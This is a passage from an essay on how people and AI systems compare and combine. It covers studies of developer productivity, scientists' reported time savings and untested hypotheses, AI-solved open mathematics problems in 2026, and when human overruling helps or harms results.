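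In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), 16 experienced developers worked through 246 tasks on software they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. They took 19% longer when AI was allowed. They had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. The study did not test AI alone, and programming tools have changed so much since then that the 19% is mostly of historical interest. The developers' misjudgment of their own speed matters more, because many studies of AI rely on what users report.

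A machine that does the whole job is usually faster than a person. Macnamara (2026) discusses a study by Jansen and colleagues in which eight language models extracted data from thousands of scientific studies. All eight together took less than an hour, and the researchers estimated that a person would need more than 6,500 hours, or over three years of full-time work. But the models' accuracy ranged from high to low depending on the kind of data. If a person checks one item in ten, and checking an item takes as long as extracting it, the job takes about 650 hours. That is still ten times faster than doing it all by hand, but it leaves nine-tenths of the items unchecked. Checking every item would take as long as doing the whole job by hand.

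### Time saved and hypotheses untested

In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 researchers in the United States and Britain. Nearly half used AI every day. On average, they said it saved them almost seven hours a week, or about a sixth of a 45-hour week, and that they put most of that time back into research. Yet about 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk.

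A backlog of untested hypotheses can grow even when testing gets faster. Suppose a laboratory thinks of ten hypotheses a month and tests all ten. If AI raises the number of ideas by 30% and the number of tests by 5%, the laboratory will have 30 untested hypotheses after a year. It will make only about 5% more discoveries, unless the AI also helps it choose better hypotheses to test. The slowest step, here experiments, again limits the overall gain. Hall makes the same point in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, and Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls validating AI-generated ideas the biggest question for science funders.

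The survey had no comparison group without AI, and the scientists may have misjudged the hours they saved, as the programmers did. The seven-hour figure also doesn't measure quality. Records of actual use are some help. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 scientists sent to ChatGPT. On average, the scientists asked for clarification, checks or changes after about a third of their requests, and more often when a request needed greater expertise. That is a good habit if the scientists are best at spotting ChatGPT's mistakes on those requests. The messages don't show how often the scientists checked an answer without telling ChatGPT, or accepted a wrong one.

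### The mathematics of 2026

AI has gone furthest ahead of people with tools in mathematics, which needs no laboratory. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been solved in the previous six months, by AI or by people with heavy AI assistance. That was more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025, when the record for one year was four. Mathematicians had been solving fewer than one a year on average, and the 2026 rate of 64 a year was at least 68 times higher. They had good notation, computers and decades to think, so a lack of time or tools can't explain the difference.

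A person with access to the same models can match this success with very little effort by leaving the work to them. *Mathematics in the Dark Forest* (Anderson, 2026) describes the method, with some irony, as finding an open problem that a respected mathematician has published, pasting a link to it into a language model with a few words of encouragement, and waiting an hour or two. Other people have added to the models' work afterwards. Pass, for example, found a simpler route to the exponent for matrix multiplication.

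The source of the models' advantage is much harder to identify. A built-in representation of mathematics would let a model match a problem to the right idea immediately, but the models also had three other advantages.

The clearest difference between people and machines is speed. A person might have needed months to try the lines of argument behind one of OpenAI's October results, while the model needed about three hours.

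The models also tried more problems than a mathematician could try before keeping the ones that worked out. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems and released results on 372, or 9%. OpenAI counted 63% of those as full solutions, which is about 6% of the original problems. If failed attempts also took three hours each, the whole effort took about 12,000 hours. That is over a year for a single agent, but thousands of copies can do it in an afternoon.

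Search is the hardest to separate from insight. A model can try one approach after another, and some of OpenAI's earlier work used swarms of 10,000 agents. Almost all of the October results came from one agent and one prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), but a single agent can still explore many dead ends in three hours. Crude search would mostly turn up counterexamples, since a counterexample only requires finding one object that breaks a rule. But counterexamples made up about a fifth of AI results on djbinder's top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. The models mostly found proofs, though they may also have found those by trial and error.

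It can be hard to tell from a finished solution whether a model recognised the right method or searched for it. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes a favourite trick, which replaces a geometric space with an object from another branch of mathematics. He found it in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". The model may have recognised without a search that the trick suited both problems, or it may have tried hundreds of known tricks until one worked. A record of its failed attempts would help to show which happened, but OpenAI published summaries of the attempts for only ten of the proofs. Either way, people had devised the trick, and the model had presumably learned it from papers.

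*Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) describes a network trained to judge moves without looking ahead. It reached a rating of 2895, as high as a strong grandmaster's, in fast online games against people. So a built-in representation can be enough for excellent play, at least when people have only a few minutes for the whole game. However, the network learned from Stockfish's judgements of millions of games, so its training depended on a great deal of search. A similar test in mathematics would give a model one attempt at each problem, without written reasoning or tools, and compare its guesses and experts' guesses about which approach will work.

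### Matching, adding and spoiling

These comparisons have three outcomes, and which one occurs depends largely on what the person does with the machine's answer.

| Outcome | Examples | What the person did |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the machine | freestyle chess by 2017; open problems pasted into a model | mostly left the answer alone |
| Adds something | early freestyle chess; the photographs of birds; Pass's simpler proof | chose between engines, caught errors, reworked the idea |
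| Makes the result worse | fake hotel reviews; the medical descriptions; slips of the mouse | overruled correct answers, left out symptoms, entered the wrong move |

The same habits can produce all three results as the machine improves. A person who is right in 60 of every 100 cases where they overrule the machine stops helping once the machine would also have been right in 60 of them. To keep helping, people have to overrule the machine less often or learn to see something it misses, as the Foldit players did when Rosetta discarded half-finished corrections. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's concepts may have become better at judging when an engine is right, but nobody tested how well they played with an engine's help.

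The formula applies only where the machine can give a complete answer. In a laboratory with a growing backlog, the scientist's main contribution may be running the next experiment.
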